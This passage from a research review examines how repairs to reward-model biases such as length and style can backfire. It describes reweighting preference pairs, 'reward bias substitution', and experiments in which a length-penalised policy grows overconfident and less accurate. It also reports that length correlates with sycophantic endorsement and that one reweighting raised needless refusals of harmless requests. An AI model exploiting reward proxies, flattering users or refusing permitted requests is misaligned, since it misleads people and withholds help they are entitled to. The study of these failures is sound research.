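The asymmetry in the search matters for safety because a long unsafe answer with a high score is the kind of bad response that REFORM had no clear advantage in finding. The search also depends on the reward model under test, and according to the paper, simple rules can't find every type of failure.

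### Giving existing pairs new weights

*Patterning in Practice* leaves the responses unchanged and adjusts how much each pair counts. Its experiments used a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs from Skywork's preference data. After ordinary training, the method samples many slightly different versions of the network that still fit the data. It then calculates a susceptibility for each training pair:

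χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair loss − average training loss)

The covariance is computed across the sampled networks. If networks with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on those comparisons. The method solves for the set of weights that would raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones, then trains a new reward model with those weights. About 5% of the weights are negative, and for those pairs the method swaps the chosen and rejected responses.

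The simple target has three parts, one each for the easy, normal and hard conditions. A finer target has fifteen, one for each condition in each of five domains. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Accuracy | Standard training | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Overall, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Overall, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
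| Chat, hard | 29.9% | 65.9% | 42.0% |
| Code, hard | 29.1% | 29.4% | 31.2% |
| Safety, should refuse, hard | 96.9% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Safety, should answer, easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| Safety, should answer, hard | 74.9% | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the gain on hard comparisons and the loss on easy ones nearly cancel, which is roughly what removing a style preference should do. Accuracy on hard code comparisons hardly changed, perhaps because the model was close to guessing on code even when styles matched, so it had little knowledge of content to use once the style preference was reduced.

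The simple target reduced accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming from 96.3% to 52.2% when the helpful answer was longer or better formatted than the needless refusal. The weights helped to find the cause. In 2,112 training pairs, the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. The method had treated them as teaching the model to prefer longer responses, although they also taught it not to refuse needlessly.

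Setting these weights back to 1 and retraining reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on hard comparisons stayed at about 14 points. The fifteen-part target almost avoided the problem but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the gains may partly reflect fitting to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a better check, but it also influenced the choice of settings. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Developers can reuse the weights within a model family, since the weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

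### How one repair can strengthen another bias

Making a reward model rely less on length doesn't guarantee a better policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias makes a policy exploit another. For this to happen, the surface features must correlate with one another and carry some information about quality. The developer must also measure the correction on fixed responses, even though the policy writes different ones once trained on the corrected score.

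A case with two features shows the mechanism. Suppose that a reward model gives length a weight of 2 and confident tone a weight of 1, both measured in standard deviations. In the starting policy's responses, the two have a correlation of −0.5, because cautious answers need more words for their qualifications. With normally distributed features and a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy shifts the average of each feature by

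shift in feature i = Σ_j (correlation of i and j × weight of j) / β

With β = 1, length shifts by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and confidence by 1 − 1 = 0. The reward for length keeps confidence from rising. If the developer removes the length weight, length shifts by −0.5 and confidence by 1, so the policy becomes more confident although the weight for confidence is still 1. A test that measures the reward model's reliance on each feature would show only that the length bias had disappeared.

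Quality can fall in the same way. If length has a correlation of 0.2 with quality, removing its weight of 2 lowers average quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other surface features.

| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
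| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes any change, even a welcome one. If length and confidence were correlated at +0.5 in the example, removing the length weight would lower the shift in confidence from 2 to 1. Under the scheme, this reduction in a second bias would count as substitution or contamination.

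They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows every response's true quality. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, repair and test responses but different starting policies. Because the test doesn't involve the starting policy, it gives the same result in all four cases, even though the trained policies turn out differently. This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores are usually misleading.

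### Length, confidence and sycophancy in practice

To look for substitution in a real policy, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted a length penalty:

R = r − λ × tokens / 100

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
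| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

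The cause is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as training pressure shifting from length to confidence, which fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models score hedged answers lower. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may leave less room to recall relevant facts, which could lower accuracy without any shift towards confidence. The penalty was also a fixed amount per token rather than an estimate of the reward model's length bias, so it may have overcorrected.

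Length and sycophancy can also be correlated, because disagreeing politely takes more words than agreeing. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for model and prompt. The association nearly disappeared when the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict.

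A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, but in the training experiment the rate at which the policy gave in to users did not change significantly. Length and sycophancy are linked in these responses, but only the confidence experiment shows a possible substitution during training.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined two corrections to already trained reward models, the length calibration by Huang and colleagues and the edit by Fein and colleagues. As with ODIN, pooling responses across prompts made the calibration look more effective than it was. On AlpacaEval, calibration lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models all ended with negative correlations, and three of these were stronger than before calibration.

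### What a convincing test would need

For anyone who proposes a repair, Lamparth and colleagues recommend four steps:

- use the repaired score for best-of-N sampling or a short period of reinforcement learning, and measure the resulting answers;
- report changes in other features, at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
- report the scale of the scores before and after the repair;
- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

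None of the 30 published repairs surveyed meets the standard. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, according to the original papers or the new tests. Another twelve improved a policy, but their papers did not report enough about other features to rule out contamination or substitution. The studies of the remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on a policy's quality.

The recommended tests detect changes in averages, so they can miss a bias that grows in some responses and shrinks in others. They cover only the features that the developer chose to measure, and they need a trustworthy measure of quality, which reward models lack. The training experiment used one policy and one reward model. Its main results concern confidence, sycophancy and factual accuracy, and they don't show whether a length repair makes a policy more likely to give harmful answers.

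By this standard, the evidence for these training methods is uneven. Yang et al. and Hong et al. trained policies with their reward models, while Moya et al. trained a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Patterning in Practice* reports only reward benchmarks, and REFORM's robustness test also measures how a reward model ranks fixed responses. CausalRM has the best evidence on safety, because its policy won comparisons on harmlessness prompts. But its length and sycophancy tests used fixed responses, so they can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit a different surface feature.
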